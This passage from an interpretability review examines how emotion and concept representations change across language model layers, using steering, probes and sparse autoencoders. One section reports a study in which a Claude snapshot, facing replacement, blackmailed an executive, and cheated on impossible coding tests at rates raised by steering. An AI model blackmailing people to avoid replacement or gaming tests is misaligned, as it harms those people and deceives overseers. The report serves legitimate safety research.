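**Feeling and not feeling.** In the first pair, a user says that they feel, or do not feel, some emotion. As described earlier, the two versions do not separate clearly at the emotion word until the late layers. At "now", the last word of the user's statement, they already separate in early layers. At the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply, they separate only in later layers.

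One experiment therefore gives three answers for where the model takes "not" into account. The two versions separate later at the emotion word than at "now", probably because the emotion word's embedding suggests the emotion and later layers have to counteract that. "Now" has no emotional content of its own, so its score comes almost entirely from context. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the results to mean that early layers encode literal content and later layers integrate meaning to plan the reply. The result at "now" fits this less well, since separating the two versions there already requires information from earlier words.

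**A safe and a dangerous dose.** In the Tylenol test, the user says they feel "really great", have just taken either 1000mg or 8000mg, and no longer have any pain, then asks for help getting more. At the digit, early layers show no clear difference in the "terrified" score, as expected, because the drug's name comes later and the text so far doesn't show what the number refers to. Over the following text, the score in late layers becomes higher for the dangerous dose, and the difference is largest at the colon before the reply.

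The user's wording is cheerful and expresses no fear in either version, so the "terrified" score must reflect the danger of the situation and not the user's stated mood. In a simpler prompt about back pain, Sofroniew and colleagues also varied the dose over a wider range. As the dose rose, the "afraid" score at the colon went up and the "calm" score went down, which is hard to attribute to any particular digit.

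**Good and hard times before a party.** In this pair, a user has been married for ten years, and things have been either "really good" or "really hard" lately. Both versions continue with the same sentence about a big anniversary party with friends and live music. At "good" or "hard", the "happy" score differs most in early layers. In the party sentence, the score barely differs in early layers, but in late layers it is still higher for the happier marriage. This late-layer difference peaks at "throwing", near the start of the sentence, continues at a low level through the rest, and is large again at the colon before the reply. Late layers thus carry the mood of the first sentence into the party sentence, even though its wording is the same in both versions.

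**Emotions of different people.** The last test uses 16 prompts in which two people feel different emotions and a later statement mentions both people again. It compares two emotion scores within a prompt instead of one score across two prompts. At the emotion words, the matching vectors are active from early layers on. At a later word such as "her", the score for that person's emotion rises only in later layers, while the score for the other person's emotion stays low throughout. So the model retrieves that person's emotion rather than merely carrying forward every emotion in the text.

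These tests are good evidence that context changes the scores with depth, but much weaker evidence of the exact layer where this happens. The dose and party comparisons each follow a single scenario through the layers, so they can't show how much the depth varies from prompt to prompt. Their results are also described only in terms of early and late layers, with no layer number given for the boundary. Finding an onset layer would require many pairs for each concept and a threshold chosen in advance.

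### From the present phrase to the next words

The colon before the reply is useful to examine because it has no emotional meaning of its own and the model has not yet written anything. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts for which a suitable reply would differ in tone from the message. In one, a user calmly dismisses weeks of sharp chest pains. They had the model write the first 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the emotion scores over those tokens. As mentioned earlier, these averages had a correlation of .87 with the scores at the colon and .59 with the scores at the end of the user's message. The "loving" score also rose between the end of the message and the colon for all eight prompts, whatever the user's mood.

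From these results and the layer tests, Sofroniew and colleagues distinguish two kinds of representation. Early-middle layers hold "sensory" representations of the emotion in the present phrase, and middle-late layers hold "action" representations of the emotion relevant to the words that come next. The earliest layers mostly reflect the emotional associations of individual words. Even the "action" representations concern only the next few words, and the researchers found no vector that reliably tracked a character's underlying mood through a whole conversation.

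Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, changed the emotion scores at the colon, and the change was larger in later layers. This gives some further support to the idea that later layers hold the tone of the coming reply, because post-training mainly changes how the assistant responds.

In ordinary text, however, the present phrase and the next one usually share an emotion, so most tokens cannot be used to distinguish the two kinds of representation. The distinction depends heavily on the colon, where the correlations come from eight prompts. These correlations support the claim that the planned tone can be read at the colon, but they do not establish the depth at which representations change from "sensory" to "action".

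### Stable relations among the emotions

The scores change a lot with depth, but Sofroniew and colleagues also found that the structure of the emotion vectors is stable. At each of 14 evenly spaced layers in the central part of the model, they calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of emotion vectors. The resulting 171-by-171 tables were much alike from the early-middle to the late layers.

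The two findings are compatible because the table only describes how the vectors relate to one another, not how strongly a particular token activates them. "Afraid" may be close to "panicked" and far from "joyful" at every layer, yet the activation in "not afraid" can project strongly onto the "afraid" vector in an early layer and hardly at all in a late one.

Much of this structure does not even require a transformer. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the extraction with a new set of 205,200 stories on Gemma 2 27B, a Google model with 46 layers that had no post-training. He compared the table at each depth with the one at layer 31, which is two-thirds of the way through:

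| Depth | Similarity to the table at layer 31 |
|---|---|
| Word embeddings, before any layer | .88 |
| Layers 0–11 | .89 |
| Layers 12–21 | .90 |
| Layers 22–26 | .98 |
| Layers 27–34 | .999 |

Averaged word embeddings already give "afraid" and "scared" a cosine similarity of .96. A similarity of .9 between two layers can therefore occur with little or no use of context. Sofroniew and colleagues expected a simple embedding model to find similar structure and treated the result as a sanity check. The rise around the middle of the model is the informative part of Hollowell's table. After that rise, the relations hardly change for many layers. In Gemma, at least, a researcher can pick any layer between 27 and 34 and find nearly the same relations.

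Hollowell did not repeat the matched-prompt tests or the steering, so the evidence from those experiments still comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Outside researchers cannot repeat the layer measurements on that model because its weights are not public.

### Steering with the vectors

A score that differs between two prompts might have no effect on the reply, so Sofroniew and colleagues also steered with the emotion vectors. The changes in Elo score described earlier, up for "blissful" and down for "hostile", came from an experiment with 35 vectors. The better an emotion's score had predicted the model's preferences without steering, the more steering with its vector tended to change them (a correlation of .85). This correlation is stronger evidence than the two examples alone that the vectors influence the model's choices.

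They also tested more harmful behaviour. In one scenario, the model acts as an email assistant and learns that another AI system will replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. They used an earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognised the scenario as a test. Without steering, the snapshot blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5% of the stream's average length raised this to 72%, and subtracting the "calm" vector raised it to 66%. Subtracting "desperate" or adding "calm" reduced it to zero.

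On seven programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time when "desperate" was subtracted at a strength of 0.1 and about 70% of the time when it was added. "Calm" had the opposite effect. Some of the transcripts with added desperation contained no emotional language, so reading the output would not have revealed the cause.

Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effects do not depend only on whether an emotion is pleasant. Adding "angry" increased blackmail at low strengths but increased it less at high ones, where the model tended to expose the affair to the whole company and lose its leverage. These results make it less likely that steering works only by making the model generally more negative.

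### What a fixed vector can miss

A low score along an emotion vector does not prove that the emotion is absent, because the model may represent it along another direction. Sofroniew and colleagues used dialogues to build one set of vectors for the speaker's emotion and another for the other participant's emotion. The two sets were nearly at right angles, and the vectors built from stories resembled the speaker set. While the assistant is speaking, the user's sadness could therefore be present in the stream but barely register on the story-based "sad" vector. Similarly, the weak early scores at "her" may mean that the model has not yet retrieved the person's emotion, or that it represents the emotion in a form this vector does not measure.

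A direction that works at one layer also may not work at another, even when the relations among the emotions look the same. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) extracted emotion vectors from two smaller open models. At each layer, they found the main axis along which the vectors varied and correlated it with human ratings of valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is). With one set of stories, the correlation in the 42-layer Gemma-4-E4B reached .79 at layer 13 and fell to near zero by layer 18. The overall arrangement of the emotions changed only gradually over those layers, so the information about valence had probably moved to other directions rather than disappeared.

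Apertus-8B showed almost the reverse, with a correlation that stayed near zero for the first half of its 32 layers and passed .60 at layer 21. A layer two-thirds of the way through would have been a good choice for reading valence from the main axis in Apertus but a poor one in Gemma-4-E4B. Some of the difference may be noise, since van der Ben and colleagues had nine stories per emotion in each set, compared with 1,200 in the Claude study.

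## How the direction of a concept changes with depth

The valence axis in Gemma-4-E4B suggests that a concept's direction can change within a few layers. Two papers by Henry, both heavily revised in August 2026, measure such changes for up to 17 concepts in dozens of models. He interprets them as evidence that a model assembles a concept over many layers. Directions do change a great deal with depth, but that alone doesn't show that later layers rebuild the concept, because they may only add to it.

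### Separation and cosine

Henry measures how far apart two classes of texts are at layer l by their separation:

S(l) = distance between the class means / √(½ × (variance of class A + variance of class B))

The variance of a class is the sum of the variances of all the numbers in its activations. The other quantity is the cosine between the concept directions at two layers, where each direction is a difference of means. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and there are two texts about frightened people and two about calm people:

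| Layer | Frightened | Calm | Difference of means | Spread | S(l) | Direction | Cosine with previous layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 0), (5, 2) | (1, 0), (1, 2) | (4, 0) | 1 | 4 | (1, 0) | – |
| 2 | (10, 0), (10, 4) | (2, 0), (2, 4) | (8, 0) | 2 | 4 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 3 | (10, 6), (10, 10) | (2, 0), (2, 4) | (8, 6) | 2 | 5 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 |

At layer 1, the class means are (5, 1) and (1, 1), which are 4 apart. Each class has a variance of 0 in the first number and 1 in the second, so the spread is √(½ × (1 + 1)) = 1 and S is 4. Layer 2 doubles every number, which doubles both the distance and the spread, so S stays the same. Dividing by the spread keeps S from rising just because residual stream vectors grow longer with depth. Layer 3 adds 6 to the second number of the frightened texts only. The difference becomes (8, 6), with a length of 10, so S rises to 5 and the direction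 changes.

S includes spread unrelated to the concept. At layers 1 and 2, all the spread is in the second number, which doesn't help tell the two groups apart. Henry points out that two layers with the same S can therefore differ in how well a classifier would do. In real models, a few numbers with very large variance can dominate the spread.

### Dividing the depth into regions

In the first paper, *The Concept Allocation Zone*, Henry computed S(l) for seven concepts in 35 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The concepts were credibility, certainty, causation, order in time, sentiment, negation and moral valence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 250 pairs of contrasting texts for each concept.

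The curve of S(l) often has several peaks. A program finds them and divides the model into regions by putting a boundary at the lowest point between each pair of neighbouring peaks. Henry calls each region a concept allocation zone, and he found an average of 2.20 regions for each pairing of a concept with a model. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, the curve for order in time peaks at layers 4 and 12 of 24.

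The first region always starts at the first layer and the last always ends at the last layer, so every layer belongs to a region, even where S(l) hardly changes. For causation in GPT-2 XL, a single region spans all 48 layers. The finding that a concept forms over an extended region is therefore partly a result of the method. Henry describes the full coverage as a property of the detector.

The number of regions depends on the detector's settings and on the texts. The detector counts a peak if it stands out by at least 0.5% of the curve's maximum. GPT-2 XL has ten regions across the seven concepts at this threshold and seven at a threshold of 10%. The average fell from 3.4 regions in the paper's first version to 2.20 when Henry repeated the analysis on a rebuilt set of texts, so some of the original regions were probably noise. In GPT-2 XL, the rebuilt set also moved the main peak for credibility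 from layer 29 to layer 45 and removed one of the two regions for causation.

For 34 combinations of concept and model with more than one peak, Henry compared the direction at a shallow peak with the direction at a deep one. The average cosine for each concept was between 0.12 and 0.41. Two random directions in these models have a cosine of about 0.02, so the shallow and deep directions are related but far from identical. The first version of the paper claimed that the encoding switches abruptly at the boundary between regions. Henry withdrew this claim because a separate check found no reliable link between the boundaries and the places where directions turn. His data are consistent with either two separate encodings or one direction that turns gradually. The data for the concept of credibility come from only four models.

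### Seven predictions

Henry published seven predictions before running the full analysis. The results for the seven concepts confirmed none of them:

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Removing a concept's direction works best in the middle of a region | Not supported. In the Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT models, the choice of layer made little difference to how well removal worked, and removal did the least damage in late layers |
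| Concepts form in a similar order in different models | Not supported |
| More abstract concepts have wider regions | Too few concepts for a test |
| Separation falls more in the last layers if the concept's words have similar output vectors | Not testable, because the prediction assumed one region per concept |
| Shallow regions in different models match each other, and so do deep ones | Left to later work, although the first version called it supported |
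| Shallow peaks reflect single words and deep peaks reflect combinations of words | Not supported. At both kinds of peak, the direction was almost at right angles to the embeddings of related words |
| The number of regions depends on the model family rather than on size | Undecided, because the sample was too small |

The second prediction is the most relevant to where concepts emerge. The first version reported a median rank correlation of 0.473 between each model's order of concepts and the average order, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was positive in all 26 models. When Henry recomputed it for 29 models, the median was 0.05, with 17 positive and 12 negative values. He could not fully reconstruct how he had obtained the original figure.

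The choice of region accounts for much of the gap. The value of 0.05 comes from locating each concept in the region with the highest composite score. This score combines how much the peak stands out, how wide the region is and how far the activations vary along a single direction. Using the region with the tallest peak instead gives 0.43. A companion study with 17 concepts also used the tallest peak and found 0.404. Some concepts may have a moderate tendency to peak before others, but it is not robust enough to predict the order in a new model.

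Even a stable order would depend on what the texts contrast. When people checked the companion study's text pairs, none of the ten they rated for moral valence was a clean contrast. The texts meant to lack moral content were morally bad. The resulting direction separates good from bad, and that distinction may form at a different depth than the one between moral and non-moral content.

### How far the direction turns

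The second paper, *Geometric Evolution Maps*, records a concept's direction at every layer of each region. The record for one region is a geometric evolution map. The study covers 17 concepts in 29 models without post-training, or 493 concept-model pairs.

The average cosine between a concept's direction at the start of a region and at its end was 0.285. The cosine was below 0.5 in 91.5% of the pairs and below 0.1 in 15.4%. Model averages ranged from 0.103 in GPT-2 to 0.489 in Qwen2.5-3B.

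Estimation error alone would lower the cosine somewhat, because two samples of texts never give exactly the same direction. To measure this, Henry split the texts for each concept in half and estimated the direction from each half at the same layer. The two estimates had an average cosine of 0.970 across seven models. This is far above 0.285, but he measured it at the peaks, where the classes are furthest apart and the estimates are best. Directions at the start of a region are noisier, so the right baseline is probably lower, though unlikely to be as low as 0.285.

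Gemma-2-2B was an exception, with a cosine of only 0.760 between the directions estimated from the two halves of the data. Henry estimates that it needs about 15 times as many pairs as GPT-2 for an equally stable direction. Splitting the data in half is an easy check to make before comparing layers, since an unstable estimate can look like a direction that changes between layers.

The average also depends on how the program divides the model into regions. A direction has more layers to change over in a wider region, and the correlation between a region's width and its cosine was −0.53. A setting that produced more, narrower regions would raise the average even if the models stayed the same. The largest change between two neighbouring layers hardly depends on width. Averaged over the pairs, it corresponded to a cosine of 0.62, so directions sometimes turn a lot in a single layer.

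All directions in the residual stream may also drift with depth, whether or not they belong to a concept that is forming. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) examined this drift for mathematical concepts in four models. A concept's vectors at neighbouring layers had a cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.90. Control pseudo-concepts gave the same values, so the drift was not specific to real concepts.

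Drift of this size could account for most of Henry's result. His regions are about 12 layers wide on average, or 11 steps from first layer to last. If every step multiplied the cosine by 0.89, the cosine would fall to 0.89¹¹ ≈ 0.28. The comparison is rough because the models and concepts differ and real steps are uneven. But the baseline of 0.970 can't rule out drift, because it is the cosine between two estimates from the same layer. A better baseline would be the start-to-end cosine for arbitrary groups of texts.

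Much of the drift was also common to all the mathematical concepts. The same study fitted one linear map between two layers on 75% of the concepts and used it to predict the vectors of the rest. For layers four apart, the predicted vectors had a cosine of 0.79 to 0.91 with the real ones, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 without the map. The relations between concepts stayed almost the same, as they did for the emotion vectors in Claude. Sampling noise may exaggerate both results, because the vectors at every layer come from the same texts.

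If all concept directions turn together with depth, comparing two concepts' directions from different layers is misleading, even when the concepts are closely related. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) therefore computes the cosine between steering directions within each layer, then averages the cosines across layers. Averaging each direction across layers first would combine vectors that are nearly at right angles and hide the relation between the concepts.

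### Waiting for the direction to settle

Henry calls the direction at the end of a region "settled" and proposes to use it at the next layer, the handoff layer. The software has always determined this layer from the boundaries on the curve of S(l). The first version of the paper said that it used a threshold on the speed of turning, but the software never contained one. The direction may still be turning at the handoff layer. The cosine between the direction at the end of a region and the direction at the next layer averaged 0.828, excluding the 45% of regions that end at the model's last layer.

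To test whether waiting until the handoff layers helps, Henry ablated the concept's direction at those layers and, in a separate run, at the peaks. He then measured how much separation remained at the model's last layer and treated the direction that left less as the more precise probe. Ablating at the handoff layers left less separation in 341 of 493 pairs (69.2%).

But the handoff layer almost always comes later than the peak. Ablating closer to the last layer leaves the model fewer layers to recover the lost information, whether or not the direction has settled. Henry therefore ran a control using one other layer at about the same depth for each region. The handoff layers outperformed these control layers in only 263 pairs (53.3%), which is indistinguishable from chance. He concludes that the handoff layer's advantage over the peak comes mainly from depth.

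An earlier control seemed to show the opposite. It compared ablation at all of a concept's handoff layers, 2.57 on average, with ablation at a single other layer, usually a much shallower one. Ablation at the handoff layers did better in 94.5% of these comparisons when Henry reran them, but mostly because he had removed the direction at more and deeper layers. He has withdrawn the claim based on this control. The corrected control is also imperfect. In 453 of the 493 pairs, no layers were left after a region, so at least one comparison layer had to come from inside it.

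There is no good evidence that classifying texts by a concept works better at the handoff layer, where the concept's direction settles, than at the peak. In 102 of the pairs, Henry also scored difference-of-means directions on held-out texts. The average AUROC at the two layers differed by less than .006, which could easily be chance.

### Rotation or accumulation

The word "rotation" suggests that a model takes an existing representation and turns it. Henry estimates each layer's direction independently, so his data show only that the directions differ. Suppose the difference between the class means is (1, 0) at an early layer, and a probe reads the first number. Later layers could change the difference in any of these ways:

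| Later layers add | New difference | Cosine with (1, 0) | Difference in the old probe's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 3) | (1, 3) | 0.32 | 1 |
| (−0.9, 0.3) | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| (−1, 3) | (0, 3) | 0 | 0 |
| (−2, 0) | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |

In the first row, the new difference has a length of √(1 + 9) = 3.16, so the cosine is 1/3.16 = 0.32. The first number has not changed, so the old probe still separates the class means by the same amount. In the second row, later layers have erased nine tenths of the original difference, but the cosine is still 0.32. The cosine alone therefore cannot show whether a model has kept a representation and added to it or erased most of it.

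Henry's average of 0.285 would result if later layers kept the original difference intact and added a second one, 3.4 times as long and at right angles to it. Additions of this size are plausible, since the distance between classes grew by much more than that over the layers in Cintas and colleagues' study. After such growth, the early difference would have little influence on the final direction, even if all of it survived. But layers may also erase earlier content, as Csordás and colleagues' results suggest, so it isn't safe to assume that they only add to it.

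The last row of the table shows a complete reversal. In the second paper, Henry ignores the sign of the cosine, so a reversal would count as no rotation, even though the old probe would classify frightened texts as calm.

An untouched component can become harder for the model to use, because each layer normalises the stream before reading it. If we consider only the class difference, normalising (1, 3) to a length of 1 gives (0.32, 0.95), so the original component reaches the next layer at about a third of its former strength. A later layer can make up for this with larger weights, but the component may still be hard to distinguish from other variation in the stream.

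### Applying one layer's probe to the others

A better test, suggested by the last column of the table, is to train a probe at one layer and apply it unchanged to the activations of another. Repeating this for every pair of layers gives a square grid. Its diagonal is the usual curve of probe accuracy, and the other cells show how well each probe transfers. The method comes from neuroscience, where researchers apply a classifier trained on brain activity at one moment to activity at other moments. *Under the Hood* (2018) used it to track grammatical information across the words of a sentence in a recurrent network, an older type of language model.

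AUROC or a correlation is a better metric here than accuracy, because later layers may shift the scores of both classes by the same amount and so put all the texts on one side of the old cut-off.

A successful transfer is more informative than a failed one. If an early probe works at a late layer, the late activations still differ along the probe's direction. If it fails, later layers may have erased the information, moved it, obscured it with unrelated variation, or rotated all directions together. One could test for this last possibility by fitting a linear map from the late layer to the early one on other concepts, then applying it before using the old probe. The tuned lens deals with a similar problem by learning a separate translation for each layer to read the model's predictions.

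Numbers are the clearest case of a concept whose code stays the same across layers. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025), Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues trained probes to recover the values of numbers in ordinary text, such as recipes or medical notes. The probes assume that the model represents numbers by a set of waves, so the activation along each direction they read rises and falls regularly as the number increases. In the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, a probe trained at one layer worked well at both nearby and distant layers, except the first and the last.

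In another test, Štefánik and colleagues trained a probe on all layers but one and applied it to the layer they had left out. On numbers it had not seen in training, the probe was close to 100% accurate at all the intermediate layers of six models. They attribute this consistency mainly to the residual stream, which carries the number's representation forward. Numbers are an easy case because the token itself supplies the value, so the model only has to preserve it. When a concept depends on several words, the model has to form it first.

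**Preferences.** In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) compared cosines and transfer directly. They had Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, repeatedly choose between two tasks, and used the choices to score how much it preferred each task. They then trained linear probes at 20 layers to predict these scores from the activation at the token that ends the user's message.

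The correlation between predicted and actual scores was already about .6 at layer 2. It rose smoothly to a plateau between layers 26 and 35, with a peak of .825 at layer 32, and then declined slowly. Gilg and colleagues found no distinct layer at which the preference direction emerges.

The probe directions formed two loose groups, one from layer 2 to layer 17 and the other from layer 29 to layer 59. The cosine between any two probes in the later group was at least about .5, while the cosine between probes from different groups was close to zero. Among layers from about 26 on, a probe from one layer predicted the scores at any other almost as well as that layer's own probe. Probes transferred poorly between early and late layers.

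The probes in the later group are nearly interchangeable, even though a cosine of .5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. A cosine can therefore be a misleading guide to whether one probe can replace another. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a similar result between models instead of between layers.

The poor transfer from early to late layers may mean that the model moves its representation of preference to another direction around the middle layers, or that the early probes relied on different information, such as the topic of the task. An experiment at layer 32 makes the second explanation plausible. Gilg and colleagues removed the probe's direction and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe predicted preferences almost as well on the same mixture of topics, but much worse on topics absent from its training data.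 Several directions can therefore predict preferences, and most of them seem to do so through topic. Testing the early probes on new topics would show whether they detect preference at all.

Steering can work best at a layer before the concept's direction stabilizes. Steering with the preference direction had its strongest effect at layer 23, before the directions settle into the later group, and almost no effect above layer 35.

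The direction that encodes word order may reverse with depth. Modern Greek allows both "Anna saw the dog" and "saw Anna the dog" with the same meaning. In *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically*, Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell the two orders apart in a 32-layer Greek version of Llama. The sentences put either the subject or the verb first inside a relative clause and were otherwise identical. Probes trained on roughly layers 5 to 19 worked well on one another's layers. A probe trained on layers 20 to 31 together had an AUROC below .5 on a range of early layers, so it tended to rank the sentences there the wrong way round.

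In those early layers, the late probe classified almost every sentence as subject-first, including 99.3% of the verb-first sentences and 98.0% of the subject-first ones. The paper emphasises the first figure, but a shift in the cut-off could explain both without any reversal. The low AUROC and the change in sign of the probes' weights around layer 22 are better evidence of a reversal.

Even so, the result may not apply to concept directions. Zacharopoulos and colleagues trained the probes on only four summary statistics of each layer's activations, such as their mean and variance. A change in how these statistics relate to word order doesn't show that a direction in the residual stream has reversed. The probes also did little better than chance in the last layers, so the signs of their weights there are less reliable.

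**What a layer adds.** Transfer shows whether an early representation survives, but not whether later layers write the concept again. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) describes training the probe on what a layer adds to the stream, h(l+1) − h(l), instead of on the stream itself. In the example where the class difference goes from (1, 0) to (1, 3), the old probe would still work, and a probe on the additions would find the new difference of (0, 3). Together, the two results would identify accumulation. But a probe on the additions can also succeed when the layer only copies the concept from another token, or when it erases the concept, since what it adds then also differs between the classes. Comparing the sign of this difference with that of the existing one helps to recognise erasure.

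## Sparse features followed from layer to layer

The methods so far start with a concept and look for its direction at each layer. Sparse autoencoders instead find thousands of directions at a layer without labels, and researchers then work out what each one responds to. If researchers could recognise the same feature at different layers, the first layer that contains it would be a natural choice of onset layer. But there are several ways to decide whether two features are the same, and a feature that counts as new under one of them can count as inherited from an earlier layer under another.

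### From an activation to a few features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few directions from a long list. Its encoder turns the activation h into a list of numbers z, almost all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from z. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, write this as

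z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ sets weak values to zero. Each position in z is a sparse feature, and the matching column of W_dec is the feature's decoder direction. Training looks for weights that minimise

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + penalty for active features

Some autoencoders have no penalty and instead keep only the k largest values in z, for example the 32 largest.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the autoencoder has features along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activation (3, 4) exactly, either as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1) or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8). The penalty is lower for the single feature than for the pair.

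Real lists are much longer. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) used autoencoders with 24,576 features at each layer of GPT-2 small, whose stream has 768 numbers. To name a feature, researchers usually look at the tokens where it is most active, or have a language model summarise those tokens.

Researchers normally train a separate autoencoder for each layer, so feature 500 at layer 10 is unrelated to feature 500 at layer 11. The autoencoders can also divide the same information differently. One might have a single feature for panic, while the other has separate features for panic attacks and bank panics. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists such splitting among the known failures of sparse autoencoders, along with features that change when training starts from a different random seed. The model may therefore already represent a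 feature's information at the previous layer, even if that layer's autoencoder has no matching feature.

### Four definitions of the same feature

One approach is to check whether two features are active on the same tokens. Balcells and colleagues ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small and correlated the activations of every pair of features from neighbouring layers. They call a feature "passed through" if it has a correlation of at least .95 with some feature at the next layer. A feature with no such match at the next layer disappears there, and one with no such match at the previous layer has just appeared.

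Laptev and colleagues instead compare decoder directions, which requires no text. For each feature of the stream after a layer, they find the highest cosine similarity with any feature of the stream before that layer. They do the same for the features of the attention output and of the MLP output. A feature that closely matches only the earlier stream is "translated", or inherited. If it also matches the attention or MLP output, it is "processed". If it matches one or both of those outputs but not the earlier stream, it is "newborn". When all the similarities are low, the method cannot classify the feature.

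One can also train a single autoencoder on activations from all layers, as Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) did in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*. Each feature then has the same index and direction throughout the model, so locating it only requires checking at which layers it is active.

A crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced, shares its features across layers but lets their directions change. It has an encoder and a decoder for each layer. Adding up what the encoders compute gives each feature i a single activation f(i) per token, from which the decoders rebuild all the layers. If a(l) is the activation at layer l and d(i, l) is the feature's decoder direction there, the loss is

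sum over layers of ‖a(l) − â(l)‖² + sum over layers and features of f(i) × ‖d(i, l)‖

The length of d(i, l) indicates how strongly the feature is present at layer l.

These definitions can give different answers even in a simple case. Suppose the stream after layer 10 contains an extra (1, 0) only on tokens about panic. Layer 11's MLP adds (0, 2) on the same tokens, so the stream then contains (1, 2). Because the two parts always occur together, an autoencoder at layer 11 will probably learn a single feature for them, along (0.45, 0.89).

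| Method | Finding | Label for the layer 11 feature |
|---|---|---|
| Firing patterns | Active on the same tokens as the layer 10 feature | Inherited |
| Decoder cosine | .45 with the layer 10 feature, .89 with the MLP's feature | New |
| One autoencoder for all layers | The feature along (1, 0) stops and one along (0.45, 0.89) starts | New |
| Crosscoder | One feature whose direction changes | Inherited but transformed |

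The model has kept the old component and added a larger one. Comparing firing patterns and using crosscoders both count features as the same if they respond to the same tokens, whereas the other two methods require the same direction. The first definition is more useful for finding the layer where a model first distinguishes panic from other topics, but the change of direction matters when choosing a direction to steer or monitor at layer 11.

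### Inherited and new features in real models

Balcells and colleagues followed a feature for panic through GPT-2 small from layer 0 to layer 5. At every step, its correlation with its successor in the next layer was between .96 and .99, so it responded to nearly the same tokens from one layer to the next. GPT-3.5 described it as terms related to panic and anxiety at layer 0, the word "panic" at layer 2, and a sense of urgency or crisis at layer 4. Given the high correlations, these changing descriptions are weak evidence that the concept becomes more abstract. Their layer 0 is the stream that enters the first layer, before attention has brought in any context, so the feature probably recognises the word "panic" rather than a frightening situation.

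Small differences can add up along such a chain. Given the correlations at each step, the features at layers 0 and 5 could in principle have a correlation as low as .64.

At each layer, more than half of the features appeared or disappeared, and in later layers about 80% did. These figures depend heavily on the threshold of .95, which came from a person judging whether the descriptions of sample pairs meant the same thing. With a lower threshold, many of the new features would count as inherited.

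Some features that look new are combinations of earlier ones. For example, a layer 2 feature for Estonia was almost never active unless two layer 1 features were also active, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names, especially in Estonia. The Estonia feature has clear predecessors, even though neither reaches a correlation of .95 with it.

A feature could also seem to disappear because the next autoencoder fails to capture it. Balcells and colleagues therefore looked for vanished features in the next layer's reconstruction error, h − ĥ, and found no sign of them, which is evidence that the autoencoder had not missed them. But they searched only along each feature's old direction, so the information could still have been present along a different one.

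Laptev and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about late layers. In the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B, they checked which of a feature's closest matches were active on the same token. In the first few layers, many features had no active match. From about layer 16, a growing share had one only in the previous stream, and after layer 18, fewer had one only in the MLP output. They suggest that later layers form fewer new features.

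The two studies used different models, but their different criteria may matter more. Laptev and colleagues counted a feature as inherited if its closest match was active on the same token, which is a much easier test to pass than a correlation of .95 over millions of tokens. They also counted only features that were active on the sampled tokens, while Balcells and colleagues counted every feature in the autoencoder, including rare ones. The two results therefore don't settle whether late layers create many features or few.

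A high correlation or cosine similarity between two features doesn't show that one causes the other. When Balcells and colleagues ablated features, the effect on the next layer tended to be larger for more strongly correlated pairs, but the relationship was weak. In Laptev and colleagues' ablation test, removing a feature's closest match switched the feature off more often than removing a random one of its five closest matches. So the closest match by cosine is a better guess at the source than the next few, although it may not be the whole source.

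### Active at one layer, but not always the same one

Lawson and colleagues found that a feature of their shared autoencoder was often active at only one layer on a given token, and that this layer could differ from token to token. They had expected features to switch on at some layer and stay on, since the residual stream carries information forward.

They measured this by treating a feature's activations as a distribution over layers. If a feature is active only at layer 3 on one token and only at layer 9 on another, the variance in layer number is 0 for each token but 9 for the two combined. If it is equally active at layers 3 to 9 on both tokens, the variance is 4 for each token and for the two combined. For real features, the variance on a single token was about 1% to 10% of the variance over all tokens. Their variance over all tokens was 54% to 88% of the variance for all features together,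 so the features were not tied to particular layers overall.

The finding that the layer depends on the token fits results from other methods. For example, Claude's emotion vectors were active from early layers at emotion words but only in later layers at a word like "her". A sadness feature would plausibly also become active at different depths depending on the token.

The finding that a feature is active at only one layer is more suspicious, because the autoencoder could produce this result by itself. It can use only 32 features for each token at each layer, so a feature has to rank in the top 32 again at every layer. Suppose a feature contributes a vector of length 3 to a stream of length 10, and later layers add other content until the stream has a length of 30. Lawson and colleagues rescale all activations to a common size before encoding them, so the feature's share falls from 0.3 to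 0.1. The feature could then drop out of the top 32 even though no layer has erased it.

The panic example shows another way this could happen. The component (1, 0) is still in the stream at layer 11, but using (0.45, 0.89) alone is sparser, so the old feature switches off. When each feature has a fixed direction, any change in a concept's direction can look like one feature ending and another beginning.

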